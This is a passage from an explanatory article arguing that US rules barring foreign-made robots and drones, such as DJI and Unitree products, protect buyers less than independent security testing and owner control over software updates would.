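The strongest reason for such rules is the concern, raised by Oslo's Yutong buses, that a government could compel a manufacturer to misuse its access to updates. The danger grows when one country supplies most of the machines, and Chinese companies made nearly 90% of the humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, according to figures in Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out*.

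The public evidence of actual misuse is much weaker. DJI says the government has never shown that DJI drones pose a threat, and it has asked an appeals court to annul the FCC's decision. In August 2026, another appeals court noted that the Pentagon had given no public reason for saying that DJI contributes to China's defence industry (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). It ordered a lower court to reconsider the case because that court had relied only on the unclassified record. Buyers can't judge the classified evidence, though it may be convincing.

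For robots, the government cited an incident in which someone gained access to as many as 7,000 foreign-made robots in American homes, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. Judging by the number, this was probably Sammy Azdoufal's accidental access to DJI vacuums, which resulted from a missing ownership check rather than an order from the Chinese government.

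Cost is the other main objection. Founders of US robot companies told reporters that reaching 65% domestic parts is nearly impossible now because many motors and sensors are too expensive or unavailable. Agility Robotics, a US maker of humanoid robots, welcomes the rule for commercial rather than security reasons, as protection from cheaper Chinese competitors.

### Why origin can't replace testing

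A robot can meet a rule about origin without being secure. If its parts cost $20,000, almost $7,000 worth can be foreign, which may easily cover the computer and the radio. It could also have a default password and still count as domestic. The Jeep that Miller and Valasek hacked was built in the United States, and Ghost Robotics, whose robots have flaws with no reported fix, is based in Philadelphia. SharkNinja is also a US company, and its flaw was a server setting, which doesn't depend on where the vacuums are made.

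The ban can even keep less secure robots in use. *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) reports that Unitree says its main existing products remain authorised in the United States, but the FCC will not authorise a new model even if it is more secure. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that foreign robots already approved can receive security updates until at least 1 January 2029. Allowing these updates is sensible, but it leaves open the route that a hostile manufacturer would use for an attack.

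Testing can't reveal what updates a manufacturer will send next year, so a buyer needs to know both how well a robot resists attack and who can change it after the sale. Independent testers can assess resistance to attack in a robot from any country. Who can change the robot depends on contracts and design, including whether the owner can inspect, delay or refuse an update. The country of origin matters most when the owner can do none of these things, and it may be reason enough not to buy a robot for a military base or a power station. For a robot lawnmower, a rule requiring a security test and owner control over updates would probably protect people better than a rule about where its motors come from.
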